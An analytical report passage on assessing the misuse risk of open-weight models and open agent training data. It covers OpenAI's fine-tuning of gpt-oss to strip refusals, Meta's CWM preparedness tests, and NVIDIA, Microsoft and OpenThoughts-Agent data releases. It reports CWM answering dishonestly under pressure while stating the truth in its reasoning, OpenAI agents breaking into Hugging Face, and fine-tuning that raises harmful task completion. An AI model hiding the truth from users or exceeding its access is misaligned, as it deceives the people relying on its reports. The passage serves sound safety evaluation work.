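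How far such training could have taken gpt-oss is uncertain. *CWM* (2025), the technical report on Meta's Code World Model, describes a small experiment in which Meta's researchers trained several 8-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of data. Adding agent trajectories raised the share of real software bugs the models fixed on the SWE-bench Verified benchmark from 18.4% to 22.1%. A gain of that size would not have turned gpt-oss into a capable attacker. But developers kept adding agent training, and by 2026 open-weight agents were close to the frontier, so it would have been a mistake to treat the clumsiness of open-weight agents in 2025 as a lasting safeguard.

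### Why OpenAI left out self-improvement

The Preparedness Framework covers a third danger, AI self-improvement, which is a model's ability to speed up AI research, including work on its own successors. A model rates High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI tested gpt-oss on programming and research tasks, both as released and without refusals. It did not retrain the model to do better at these tasks, explaining that gpt-oss was not close to High and that a modest amount of extra training was unlikely to change that, because the model had already trained on many similar tasks.

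For gpt-oss in August 2025, this was a reasonable judgement. OpenAI's hosted o3 and o4-mini scored higher on the self-improvement benchmarks, and anyone who wanted help with AI research could already use them. The cyber experiment also offers some support, since training on a few hundred agent tasks barely changed the score. But gpt-oss was only two points behind o4-mini on a test that required models to reproduce code changes made by OpenAI staff.

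The reasoning is weaker as a rule for later releases. The imagined attacker has bad intentions and a limited budget, but AI companies are the most likely to automate AI research, and they do it openly and spend far more. They have no refusals to remove, and they would train on many thousands of tasks. A worst-case test of self-improvement would have to imitate a well-funded AI developer, which would cost much more than OpenAI's experiments. It is also less clear than in biology what result should stop a release.

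### Biology, and benchmarks used as training data

The retraining made more difference in biology, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it learned to use a browser better. The retrained model scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's tests and below o3 on the others. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

OpenAI also compared the retrained gpt-oss with three other open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. Gpt-oss was generally the strongest of the four, though on most tests at least one of the others came close. OpenAI did not retrain the other models, and it gave most of them no browser. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added to the risk, because an attacker could have retrained one of the others instead. It also means that nobody measured how dangerous the existing open models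 could become, which is what matters for absolute risk.

Some of the training material came from public benchmarks, including WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions written to measure hazardous knowledge, and BioLP-Bench, which tests whether a model can spot errors in laboratory protocols. The 264 security challenges came from public competitions. Reinforcement learning needs only tasks and a way to score them, so a published test of a dangerous skill can also be used as a small training set for it. The direct danger is probably modest, since these collections are small and OpenAI's training on the security challenges achieved little.

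The damage to testing is more serious, because once a model has trained on a benchmark, a high score may only mean that it has seen the questions. OpenAI dealt with this by holding back its professional security challenges and having scientists write up 52 laboratory protocols that are not available online. Other labs cannot assume that the models they test are equally unfamiliar with the questions. Seven weeks after OpenAI's study, Meta used both WMDP and BioLP-Bench to assess its own model. OpenAI's experiment did not spoil those results, because Meta compared its model with the public gpt-oss and OpenAI never released the retrained one. But any downstream developer can train on the same questions, either deliberately or because they appear in a large web dataset, so private tests are becoming more important.

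### Outside review and the decision to release

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the experiments and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI also asked METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to examine the method before release. They made 22 recommendations, and the model card reports that OpenAI acted on 11. For example, it added training data on protocol errors and built a new test from unpublished protocols.

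This was more scrutiny than most open models get, but OpenAI set the limits of the review. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account, and could propose only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

METR's main remaining concern was that High lacked clear criteria. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not disclose them. Outsiders can therefore see that the retrained model mostly scored below o3, but not how close either model was to the High threshold. The gap may have been small. According to METR, o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, so the argument that it was below High rested largely on the fourth, a test of protocol errors. OpenAI was already treating another product,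 ChatGPT agent, as High in biology, though it offered that product only as a hosted service.

The release looks defensible given what OpenAI measured, because the tests were demanding for their time and open models of similar ability already existed. The weakest part is that OpenAI did not disclose what result would have stopped the release, so readers cannot judge how convincing the worst-case test is.

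### How small steps add up

SecureBio found that the retrained gpt-oss generally did better than DeepSeek R1-0528, then the strongest open model available. While OpenAI was still testing, Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, and OpenAI found that both were competitive with the retrained gpt-oss in biology. Their availability lowered the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss, although the model itself was no safer.

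The small steps that OpenAI's researchers warn about can add up, as an invented example shows. Suppose experts agree that a model scoring 60 on a test of some dangerous skill is too dangerous to publish, and the best open model scores 45. Each lab will release a new model only if it scores at most 3 points above the best open model available.

| Release | Best open model before | New model | Added by this release | Added since the start |
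|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 48 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 48 | 51 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 51 | 54 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 54 | 57 | 3 | 12 |
| 5 | 57 | 60 | 3 | 15 |

Although all five labs follow the rule, the fifth release reaches the danger line. With one release every three months, this takes a little over a year. It happens sooner if an attacker can add 5 points to any of these models by retraining it. The fourth release would then score 62, but a lab that tests only the published version would measure 57.

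A fixed baseline would catch the problem earlier. If the labs agreed that open models could score no more than 10 points above the original 45, they would have to stop before the fourth release. An absolute limit of 60 would block the fifth. Either rule is hard to keep without an agreement, because the lab that has to stop has raised the score no more than earlier labs did and will suspect that a competitor is about to publish anyway. The example is simplified, since risk doesn't rise in a straight line with a test score.

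The baseline of openly available models changed in 2025. When Meta assessed Code World Model that September, it used gpt-oss-120b as one of three models to represent what people could already download.

### Meta's assessment of Code World Model

Code World Model is a coding model with 32 billion parameters. Meta trained it on 3 million trajectories of an agent working on software, and on records of what happens inside a program as each line runs. The idea was that a model able to predict what code does will write better code. Meta released the finished model and versions from earlier in training, so that researchers could develop it in other ways. Meta's *Code World Model License* (2025) allows only noncommercial research, and Meta requires people to share their contact details before downloading the model from Hugging Face.

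Song, Ney and colleagues (2025) published the risk assessment, *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, on September 24, 2025. A later copy (Meta, 2026) is dated May 11, 2026, but the models in it are from summer 2025. Meta compared CWM with gpt-oss-120b, its own Llama 4 Maverick, and Alibaba's 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder.

Meta looked for skills that could lead to disasters named in its Frontier AI Framework, such as an automated break-in to a well-protected company network or the spread of biological weapons to people with little training. In the security tests, each model had a command line, a Python shell, and ten 15-minute tries at each task. The table shows some of the results.

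| Test | CWM | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous cyber knowledge (WMDP) | 63.6% | 61.4% | 69.0% | 70.5% |
| Professional security challenges solved, of 40 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 7 |
| Practice machines fully broken into, of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Working attacks on compiled programs, of 12 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Practical molecular biology | 32.7% | 47.4% | 38.5% | 41.8% |
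| Practical virology | 23.8% | 40.7% | 25.7% | 27.3% |
| Honesty under pressure | 44.8% | 87.3% | 48.4% | 49.8% |

The agents failed on the ten practice machines even though Meta told them what kinds of vulnerability to look for and, when they got stuck on a step, gave them the correct result so they could move on to the next. CWM completed 41% of the steps on average.

CWM never clearly beat the strongest of the three other models in security, chemistry or biology. Meta concluded that the release was unlikely to increase catastrophic risk, rated the model "moderate" and published it. That conclusion depends heavily on the comparison. CWM did about as well as human experts on the two biology tests in the table, where the experts scored 33% and 22%. A good score on these multiple-choice tests does not show that a model could guide someone through real laboratory work, but without the other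 models to compare against, Meta would have needed to explain CWM's scores much more fully.

### Honesty and other tendencies

Meta also checked for misaligned tendencies, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developer or user wants. It reported one test in detail, a benchmark called MASK, which uses 1,000 scenarios to pressure a model into contradicting its own knowledge. In the cases where testers could establish that knowledge, CWM gave honest answers 44.8% of the time. Qwen3-Coder and Llama 4 Maverick did only slightly better, while gpt-oss-120b scored 87.3%.

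CWM's score rose to 55.5% when the graders could also read its reasoning, because the model often stated the truth there and left it out of the answer. This matters for agents because a busy user may read only the final report. When instructions told the model to think through conflicts between honesty and its orders, its score based on answers alone rose to about 57%. Meta had not checked whether those instructions made CWM worse at other tasks, and a downstream developer can leave them out.

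Meta also tested whether CWM resisted correction or sought power. It reported no concerning findings but withheld the results because it considered the research too immature to interpret. Caution about weak tests is reasonable, but these are among the results outsiders would most want to see for a model built to act on its own. The "moderate" rating covers only the catastrophic risks, so the poor honesty score did not affect it.

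### How the two methods compare

Meta's tests did not include retraining CWM to make it more dangerous. Meta assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, and called adversarial retraining a valuable direction for later work. The assumption is hard to defend for open weights, because one expert can retrain the model and publish the result for anyone to download. Meta also released the model and its intermediate versions expressly for further research, so it could expect skilled people to modify them.

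Zhang argues that labs should describe the attacker before they run any tests, using six attributes that include technical skill, knowledge of the subject, money and time. The two assessments show why this would help. OpenAI assumed an expert with a large computing budget, while Meta assumed someone who can't retrain a model at all. Their ratings of "not High" and "moderate" therefore describe the risk from different attackers, which a reader who sees only the ratings could easily miss.

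Meta's comparison was fairer in one respect. It ran all four models in the same simple scaffold and retrained none of them, whereas OpenAI compared a retrained model with rivals it had not retrained, explaining that it lacked the capacity to retrain every rival. But Meta's equal treatment is informative only if retraining would help all four models by a similar amount, and Meta had no evidence on whether it would.

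The simple scaffold may also have led the tests to understate CWM's ability. In Meta's own coding tests, the model fixed 53.9% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified with all the tools it had trained with, but only 42.1% when limited to commands. In the OpenHands scaffold it fixed between 36% and 42.6%. The security tests used a scaffold closer to the commands-only setup, which Meta acknowledges as a limitation. Nobody knows whether better tools would have helped as much with hacking as with fixing bugs, but an attacker would try them.

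A stronger release test would combine the two methods. The lab would retrain its own model and at least the best existing open one, give both good scaffolds, and publish in advance the score at which it would not release its model. This would cost more than either company's assessment. Small labs might not be able to afford it, but they could share results for existing open models, since published weights do not change.

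### Tests of later models

OpenAI's study drew attention to the method, and the researchers presented it at ICLR in 2026. But neither company appears to have published a similar test for a later open model by December 2026. Later in 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models that sort content by a developer's own safety rules. Neowin's *OpenAI unveils new open-weight models for AI safety* describes them as fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss, so the August results remain relevant to them. Meta's copy of May 2026 still lists malicious fine-tuning as something the company intends to explore.

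The August 2025 results are of little use for judging the open models of late 2026, which are much better agents. OpenAI's researchers wrote that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach High. They said safe releases would then need new methods, such as ways to stop users from training a model for certain tasks, as well as stronger defences in society against biological and cyber threats.

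## Open agent training data: Nemotron and OpenThoughts-Agent

In OpenAI's 2025 tests, gpt-oss failed at hacking mainly because it performed poorly as an agent. Training on ordinary tool use would reduce that weakness, and in 2026 several organisations published material for such training. NVIDIA released training data with its Nemotron models. Microsoft released Orchard, a set of tools, trajectories and instructions for training agents. A team drawn mostly from universities released OpenThoughts-Agent, a dataset of 100,000 trajectories, along with the experiments that guided its design. These groups wrote very little about misuse when describing their releases.

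### What NVIDIA publishes

*Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), the paper on OpenThoughts-Agent, points out that DeepSeek published the weights of its V4 model with more than 50 pages on its design and training, but only two paragraphs on the data.

NVIDIA shares far more. It released Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open-weight model with 550 billion parameters, on June 4, 2026. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes later training stages that focused on agents. The model fixes 71.9% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, whereas Meta's CWM fixed 53.9% in September 2025.

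In the model card, NVIDIA (2026) lists 226 training datasets totaling 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Most of this is web text, code and mathematics for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. NVIDIA's July post *Data for Agents* (2026) reports that the company's open data includes more than 10 trillion pretraining tokens and millions of examples for post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant or an agent.

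The post-training examples matter most for agents. NVIDIA made many of them by giving tasks to existing models and recording their work. These are some of the sets in the card:

| Content | Examples | Teacher models |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls (the larger of two sets) | 707,967 | DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.6, gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2 |
| Tasks in OpenCode, a coding agent | 614,773 | gpt-oss-120b |
| Agent tasks in varied fields | 281,537 | DeepSeek and Qwen3 models |
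| Software fixes made without a full agent loop | 242,536 | gpt-oss-120b |
| Terminal work and reasoning | 96,881 | Nine models, including Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7 |
| Telecoms customer service | 12,455 | gpt-oss-120b |

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b taught several of these sets. OpenAI's tests before its release did not measure how much it could teach other models.

NVIDIA also publishes its training recipe and the environments it used for reinforcement learning. It offers the model for commercial use under the OpenMDW 1.1 licence. Anyone can download a sample of the data, but people who want the rest of the code, mathematics and multilingual data need NVIDIA's approval. The licence then lets them train models on it. NVIDIA keeps some datasets private, including several it bought and one of software tasks named after the OpenHands scaffold. In August, NVIDIA (2026) released a smaller model, Nemotron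 3.5 Lightning, under the same licence as the first model and recommended it for long-running autonomous agents.

### NVIDIA's reasons

NVIDIA's main argument is that when a model calls tools and acts across several systems, developers need to be able to inspect the data that shaped its behavior. NVIDIA adds that other researchers can't reproduce a model from its weights alone, and that models trained on the same narrow pool of data will start to resemble one another. Synthetic data, which a model writes, could widen that pool, because a company can share examples that reflect its work without exposing its customers or trade secrets. The post does not mention NVIDIA's commercial reason for sharing data, which is that it sells the chips on which most people train agents.

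NVIDIA's own work gives some support to the argument about inspection. The company audited its synthetic data and found that some teacher models occasionally wrote reasoning that favoured particular political entities or promoted nationalistic narratives. It searched for such passages by keyword and removed the trajectories that contained them. Outsiders can search the published data for other faults in a similar way. If they had only the finished weights, they could notice a bias but would struggle to trace it to a particular teacher model.

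Inspecting training data has limits, though. Nobody can read millions of trajectories, which is why NVIDIA built an interactive map that groups similar prompts. Reading the data also explains less about how a model behaves after reinforcement learning, because the data consists of tasks and the model works out its own way of solving them. Raoof and colleagues ran the same reinforcement learning on the same starting model with two different sets of tasks, and the results differed in ways few people would have predicted from reading the tasks. The agent made 31% more tool calls and corrected itself 81% more often after practising on short programming puzzles, but made 8% fewer calls and corrected itself 59% less often after practising on freelance-style jobs.

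So open data helps most with habits that a model copied from its training data. That is useful because imitation is a large part of how developers train agents, but open data doesn't replace tests of the finished model.

### Misuse and the Nemotron model card

In the card, NVIDIA doesn't assess how someone might misuse the data, as distinct from the model. It describes filters for the post-training data that remove malformed examples, repetitive reasoning and the political material, and that check licences, but none that remove examples that could make an agent more dangerous. In the ethics section, NVIDIA asks developers to make sure the model suits their industry, to deal with unforeseen misuse of their products, and to keep the model's guardrails unless they replace them with similar ones.

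That advice is for people who run Nemotron. Nemotron's guardrails don't carry over to a different model trained on the data. NVIDIA's training mix includes safety examples, among them a set of 44,091 and a multilingual set of 132,067, but a developer who wants only the coding trajectories can leave them out.

The card lists a synthetic dataset on "malicious code and agentic security" without giving its size or naming the model that generated it. NVIDIA probably uses the dataset to teach Nemotron to recognise attacks and refuse to help with them. But examples of malicious code can also teach a model to write it, depending on how they are labelled. The entry doesn't explain what the examples contain, which a separate assessment could clear up.

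The approval step could serve as a safeguard if NVIDIA used it to turn away suspicious applicants, but the card lists no criteria for approval. NVIDIA may have reviewed the data internally, and it publishes separate notes on the model's safety. But the card itself, which describes in detail where the data came from, doesn't discuss what a malicious user could gain from it.

### Microsoft's Orchard

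Microsoft researchers described Orchard in a paper in May 2026, and Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) lists Orchard's public release under news for the week of August 3. An agent that practises fixing software needs a fresh sandbox for every attempt, and training may require thousands at once. Orchard's central program creates these sandboxes, passes commands to them and removes them afterwards.

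*Orchard* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost of running 128 sandboxes for 240 hours. Two commercial services would charge $7,078. Orchard would cost $3,362 on ordinary rented machines and $673 on spare capacity that the cloud provider can take back at short notice.

Microsoft also released the data and training methods for three kinds of agent. For the coding agent, the team recorded 107,000 trajectories from two strong open-weight models. Most earlier projects kept only successful attempts, but this team also kept the productive parts of failed ones. After reinforcement learning, a model that uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time fixed 69.7% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified. The score rose to 73% when a second, smaller model chose the best of several attempts. The team trained the smaller model on leftover trajectories from 20 earlier experiments.

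The browser agent needed much less data, with 400 demonstrations and 2,200 practice tasks. It has 4 billion parameters and completed an average of 68.4% of the tasks on three web benchmarks, well above the 235-billion-parameter model that supplied its demonstrations. A model trained only to imitate another would be unlikely to outperform it by so much. Peng and colleagues credit reinforcement learning, in which the agent could discover methods missing from the demonstrations.

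Microsoft Research trained its third Orchard agent, a personal assistant, on just 200 synthetic tasks. Orchard records a scaffold's calls to the model, so it can train the model inside the same scaffold that customers will use. *Orchard* reports that training this way in Codex, OpenAI's coding scaffold, raised the model's success rate on assistant tasks from 18.6% to 51.5%.

Microsoft hopes the release will help researchers "build more capable open agents more quickly". Its post explains how that would lower costs and make experiments easier to repeat, but does not discuss misuse. People who worry about the pace of AI development would see speeding up work on agents as part of the risk.

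### How OpenThoughts-Agent turns data into an agent

The OpenThoughts-Agent team released its dataset in June 2026 and described the process in enough detail for others to copy it. The team ran more than 100 experiments, changing only one step of the process in each. In most of them, it trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, on 10,000 trajectories and tested it on three benchmarks.

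The first step, choosing tasks, made the largest difference. The team compared 95 sources. Models trained on the best source for software repair, a collection of artificially created bugs, fixed 32% of a sample of 100 SWE-bench bugs, while models trained on the worst source fixed none. Questions posted on a computer help forum did more for performance on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of difficult command-line jobs. The team therefore mixed the top four sources: two collections of software issues, the help forum, and a forum about the cryptocurrency Tezos. Having a language model rewrite the tasks to make them harder or clearer did not reliably help at this scale, but selecting tasks on which GPT-5 wrote long answers, a rough sign of difficulty, did help.

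Next, a teacher model attempts the tasks in a sandbox while software records every step. Of the five teachers the team compared, GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest on the benchmarks, but its trajectories made the worst training data. Qwen3-8B averaged 11.9% after training on them and 18.2% after training on trajectories from GLM-4.7, an older and weaker model. The team doesn't explain this result. One possibility is that a very capable agent skips steps that a small model still needs to see.

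The team then discards trajectories with fewer than five turns, the filtering rule that worked best. Longer trajectories also contain more text, so the team repeated the comparison with the same amount of text in both sets, and the rule still raised the average score from 14.5% to 18%. This is the only filter on finished trajectories in the final recipe, and it doesn't check whether the teacher solved the task or whether the trajectory contains anything dangerous.

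The fourth step is supervised fine-tuning. The team trained Qwen3-32B, a larger model from the same family, on 100,000 trajectories, going through the set five times. This was the last step for that model.

For an 8B model, the team added reinforcement learning. At each step, the model attempted 64 tasks eight times each, and a verifier gave every attempt a 1 if all the tests came out as they should and a 0 otherwise. The training method compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same task. For k attempts with rewards r₁ to rₖ, the basic signal for attempt i is

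rᵢ − (sum of the other rewards) / (k − 1)

If two of eight attempts succeed, each success gets a signal of 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86, and each failure gets 0 − 2/7, or about −0.29. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every signal is zero.

The order of the training steps matters because reinforcement learning needs successes to learn from. It did almost nothing for the original Qwen3-8B, which rarely solved a task. After the model had learned to imitate a moderate number of trajectories, reinforcement learning raised its score on the SWE-bench sample from 23.7% to 35.7%. The most effective tasks for reinforcement learning were the short programming puzzles, which had ranked 85th of 95 as material for imitation. As the run continued, however, the agent worked for longer and longer, until it ran out of time on most tasks and its reward collapsed.

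### What the training achieved and what it cost

The table compares the trained 32B model with the original Qwen3-32B and with Nemotron-Terminal-32B, the best earlier model with open training data of the same size and generation. All scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-32B | Nemotron-Terminal-32B | OpenThoughts-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 29.1 | 41.9 | 54.0 |
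| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | 7.5 | 25.1 | 26.2 |
| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 28.9 | 24.9 | 32.4 |
| BFCL (calling tools) | 68.3 | 69.1 | 85.9 |
| MedAgentBench (health records) | 6.8 | 62.6 | 47.8 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 9.7 | 22.3 | 23.6 |
| FinanceAgent (financial research) | 9.3 | 40.7 | 44.0 |
| Average | 22.8 | 40.9 | 44.8 |

Training on the data nearly doubled the original model's average benchmark score. The team tested on the last five benchmarks only after finishing its experiments. Training on software repair, computer help and cryptocurrency questions made the model several times better at working with health records and financial filings. Much of what it learned must therefore have been general skill in using tools. None of the seven benchmarks measures whether the model will carry out a harmful request.

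More data continued to help if it was varied. Increasing the dataset from 31,600 to 100,000 trajectories made no clear difference when the team just recorded more attempts at the same tasks. The team then rewrote its 997 Tezos questions into more than 21,000 variants. With these variants included, the same increase in size added 7.7 percentage points on the SWE-bench sample and 5 points on Terminal-Bench.

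The final training run took about five hours on 24 computing nodes with four chips each. That is about 480 chip-hours, or about $1,000 at the rental price of $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier for gpt-oss. The paper's timings don't fully agree, so the true cost could be a few times higher, but it would still be a tiny fraction of the estimated $4.2 million for training gpt-oss-120b. Reinforcement learning on the 8B model used 24 chips for about 46 hours, or roughly $2,200 at the same price.

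Finding the recipe cost much more than following it. One hundred experiments, at the team's figure of 160 chip-hours each, would use 16,000 chip-hours, or about $32,000, before the cost of running the teacher models. Anyone who downloads the dataset benefits from that work for free.

### Which kind of data helps most

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, studied what a developer should collect. Their experiments varied the number of environments, the number of tasks and the number of attempts per task separately. For each, they fitted a curve of the form

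L = K × D^(−α) + L∞

Here L, the negative logarithm of the success rate, measures failure. D is the amount of one kind of data, K is a constant, and L∞ is the failure that would remain no matter how much of that data the developer added. A larger exponent α means that failure falls faster as data is added. For an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and code, α was 0.41 for environments, 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for attempts. Doubling the number of environments therefore reduces the avoidable failure, L − L∞, by about 25%, compared with about 16% for tasks and 7% for attempts.

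The order was the same in all 21 tested combinations of model, training method and subject. The benefit of environments came mostly from new "worlds", such as a code repository or website the agent had not seen, and less from changing the tools within a familiar one. With few environments, adding tasks hardly helped. Dividing the budget in the recommended proportions made training up to 1.7 times as efficient as the usual practice of collecting more attempts.

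These results come from models of at most 14 billion parameters, and He and colleagues are more confident in the order of the exponents than in their exact values. The OpenThoughts-Agent results for imitation are consistent with these findings on repeated attempts. But widening the mix from the best eight sources to the best sixteen lowered every score, so variety alone isn't enough.

This suggests that environments deserve more scrutiny than trajectories when a lab decides what to publish. A few thousand well-made environments could help other developers more than a much larger collection of trajectories.

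### What the data adds to the weights

Someone who already has the weights of a strong agent gains little capability from these trajectories. GLM-4.7, the teacher for OpenThoughts-Agent, is downloadable, so anyone who wants its skills can run it. NVIDIA has already trained Nemotron 3 Ultra on its own agent data. For a malicious user, removing the refusals from one of these models would be faster than training another model on the trajectories.

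The data is more useful to someone who wants a different agent from those already available. It can turn a smaller model, which runs cheaply on private hardware, into a competent agent. It also lets a developer choose which habits to teach and leave out the examples that teach caution. The OpenThoughts-Agent team used Qwen3 throughout to keep its comparisons fair, although Qwen3.5 was already available, but anyone can now apply the recipe to a newer base model. A newer model may already have learned much of what the data teaches, and would then gain less than the 22 points that Qwen3-32B gained.

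Orchard's browser agent also suggests that weights, some starting trajectories and good environments are more powerful together than the trajectories are alone.

### Small groups and large labs

Supporters of open data often say it helps small groups catch up, and the evidence for this is fairly good for groups that use the data. A university group with a few thousand dollars can now train an agent that beats every earlier open-data model of its size. Orchard's cheaper sandboxes help groups with small budgets most, since the difference between $673 and $7,078 matters little to a large lab.

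Most small groups would struggle to make this kind of data themselves. The OpenThoughts-Agent team came from more than 20 institutions, used publicly funded supercomputers in Europe and the United States, and received help from the company whose sandboxes it used. Most small groups also can't use the pretraining data, because few organisations can afford to train on 10 trillion tokens.

Large labs can also download everything, and they don't have to publish anything in return. They probably learn little from the trajectories, since their own models are better than the teacher models, but the environments and findings are more valuable to them. A lab with thousands of idle chips can use a new collection of environments within days, and the finding that the strongest model was the worst teacher could save it money on its own experiments.

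Open trajectories probably help small groups more than large labs, relative to what each already has, and so narrow the gap between them. Open environments may not, because their benefit depends on how much computing power a developer has for training models in them. Nobody has measured either effect directly, and the groups that release data generally can't see how large labs use it.

### The misuse question in a conference checklist

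Researchers who submit papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, fill in a checklist that includes a question on whether they describe safeguards for releasing data or models "that have a high risk for misuse". The checklist gives language models, image generators and datasets scraped from the web as examples.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, answered "N/A" (not applicable). The team, at Salesforce, studied agents that write notes to themselves after each task and consult them later. The main experiments consisted of about 18,000 attempts at web tasks, such as searching a shop or updating customer records. The researchers released the trajectories and wrote that they "do not anticipate a significant risk of misuse". They also wrote that the paper introduces no new datasets, which suggests that they saw the trajectories as a by-product of the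 research rather than as potential training data.

The answer is reasonable for this release. The tasks are harmless, and the agent, which ran on the small model GPT-5-mini, failed nearly half the tasks on the main benchmark. The trajectories also have scientific value because other researchers can use them to check the study's finding that agents often learned the wrong lessons from their own experience, for example by reminding themselves to use a programming interface that didn't exist in their environment.

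The form encourages a short answer, however. Under its guidance, "N/A" means that the paper poses no such risks, a stronger claim than Ye and colleagues made in their explanation. The question is about "high risk" releases, so researchers who consider the risk low have no reason to estimate it. Under another part of the guidance, researchers should point out any direct path to harmful uses, but need not do so for generic methods that merely make training faster. Agent trajectories fall somewhere between generic methods and work with a direct path to harm.

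Raoof and colleagues are more direct about the danger. In a note on broader impacts, they call agentic models "inherently dual-use", meaning that people can use the same abilities for good or harm. Their example of harm is unauthorised actions on shared systems. They advise users to run the models in sandboxes under human oversight, which helps careful users but won't stop someone who wants to cause harm.

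### Is agent data dual-use?

One argument for expecting no significant misuse is that a recording of an agent fixing a pricing error contains no secrets or instructions for a crime. Another is that someone who wants to break into a computer can download a stronger agent than these datasets would produce, instead of training one. Almost any improvement in software could help a criminal somewhere, so calling every such improvement a misuse risk would make the term meaningless. Requiring researchers to write about misuse might also produce boilerplate that nobody reads and lead small groups without legal departments to stop publishing.

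Releasing agent training data openly also has safety benefits, because people who study how agents go wrong need records of it happening. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the latter's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called for mandatory disclosure of what agents were told and did in such incidents, according to Info-Tech Research Group. Researchers who have worked with large public collections of trajectories will be better prepared to interpret those records.

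One argument against releasing this data is that it teaches a model habits that carry over to other work, such as checking results, recovering from errors and persisting with a long task. These habits are more dangerous than any single trajectory, and gpt-oss lacked them when it tried to hack. The OpenThoughts-Agent results show that training on ordinary trajectories can improve such skills, even in fields the training never covered. Since the improvement reached finance and medicine, it would probably reach computer intrusion too. Terminal-Bench 2.0 includes some security tasks, but its overall score doesn't show how much the model improved on them.

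As with gpt-oss, an attacker could also let an honest developer do the training and then use the published model. Small additions from many datasets can accumulate, as they do with open weights, and some of this training may also weaken refusals.

Both sides have a point, because they are mostly talking about different things. A single set of ordinary trajectories adds very little to what an attacker could do today, as the first side argues, but the second is right that such data makes agents more capable in general, an effect that people overlook when they judge one dataset alone. How much that matters depends on whether defenders and safety researchers gain as much from better agents as attackers do.

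It would make sense to match the scrutiny to the scale of the release. A few thousand web trajectories that accompany a paper don't need a formal risk assessment. NVIDIA and Microsoft, however, publish far more data, along with environments or the tools to run them, and have the resources to check how the data affects models. They could train a common open model on it and compare the model's hacking ability and harmful completion rate before and after. Both companies already train models on their data to show that it works, so the extra work would mostly be running the tests.

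A small change would support the claim that the data poses no significant risk. A large change would give the publisher reason to find which part of the data caused it and perhaps withhold that part. This is easier with a dataset than with a model, because a publisher can leave out one group of environments and still release the rest. The test would not be conclusive, since others can combine the data with material that the publisher never considered. But it would give the publisher a measurement instead of an expectation, for a small fraction of what the data cost to make.

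## Experiments on how agent training data changes a model's safety

Researchers have already run small versions of the before-and-after test that NVIDIA and Microsoft could run on their data. Most of them used harmless-looking data to look for unintended effects, whereas OpenAI removed gpt-oss's refusals on purpose. The researchers' models usually became more dangerous, though not always because they had stopped refusing.

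### Fine-tuning on harmless tasks

In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) at the Korean university KAIST considered a well-meaning developer who trains a finished model on ordinary demonstrations to make a specialised agent. They fine-tuned three open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to browse the web and, separately, to solve problems by writing code. They also fine-tuned two hosted models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on the coding data.

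The web agents then attempted 165 useful tasks, such as planning a route or updating an account, and 63 harmful ones. The coding agents wrote code to do household chores in a text simulation, and were also tested on RedCode-Exec, a benchmark of requests to run dangerous code. The table gives the results before and after fine-tuning, in per cent.

| Model and kind of task | Useful tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
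|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 2.4 → 22.4 | 23.8 → 61.9 | 31.7 → 7.9 |
| GLM-4-9B, web | 5.5 → 17.0 | 27.0 → 54.0 | 3.2 → 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 3.0 → 7.3 | 14.3 → 57.1 | 3.2 → 12.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 71.8 → 71.8 | 43.4 → 66.1 | 15.2 → 2.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, code | 22.6 → 72.6 | 63.3 → 72.4 | 13.7 → 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, code | 70.2 → 85.5 | 58.3 → 86.0 | 6.0 → 3.1 |
| GPT-4o mini, code | 41.1 → 70.2 | 30.1 → 42.0 | 40.1 → 37.0 |
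| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 50.8 → 83.9 | 50.2 → 77.8 | 19.9 → 3.2 |

The harmful completion rate rose in every row. Hahm and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning makes models more likely to carry out harmful tasks and less likely to refuse them, but refusals didn't fall in every case. On the 63 harmful web tasks, GLM refused three after training, up from two, and Qwen refused eight, up from two. Qwen also completed 36 of the 63 tasks, up from nine. Before training, it had neither refused nor completed the other 52, presumably because it tried them and failed.

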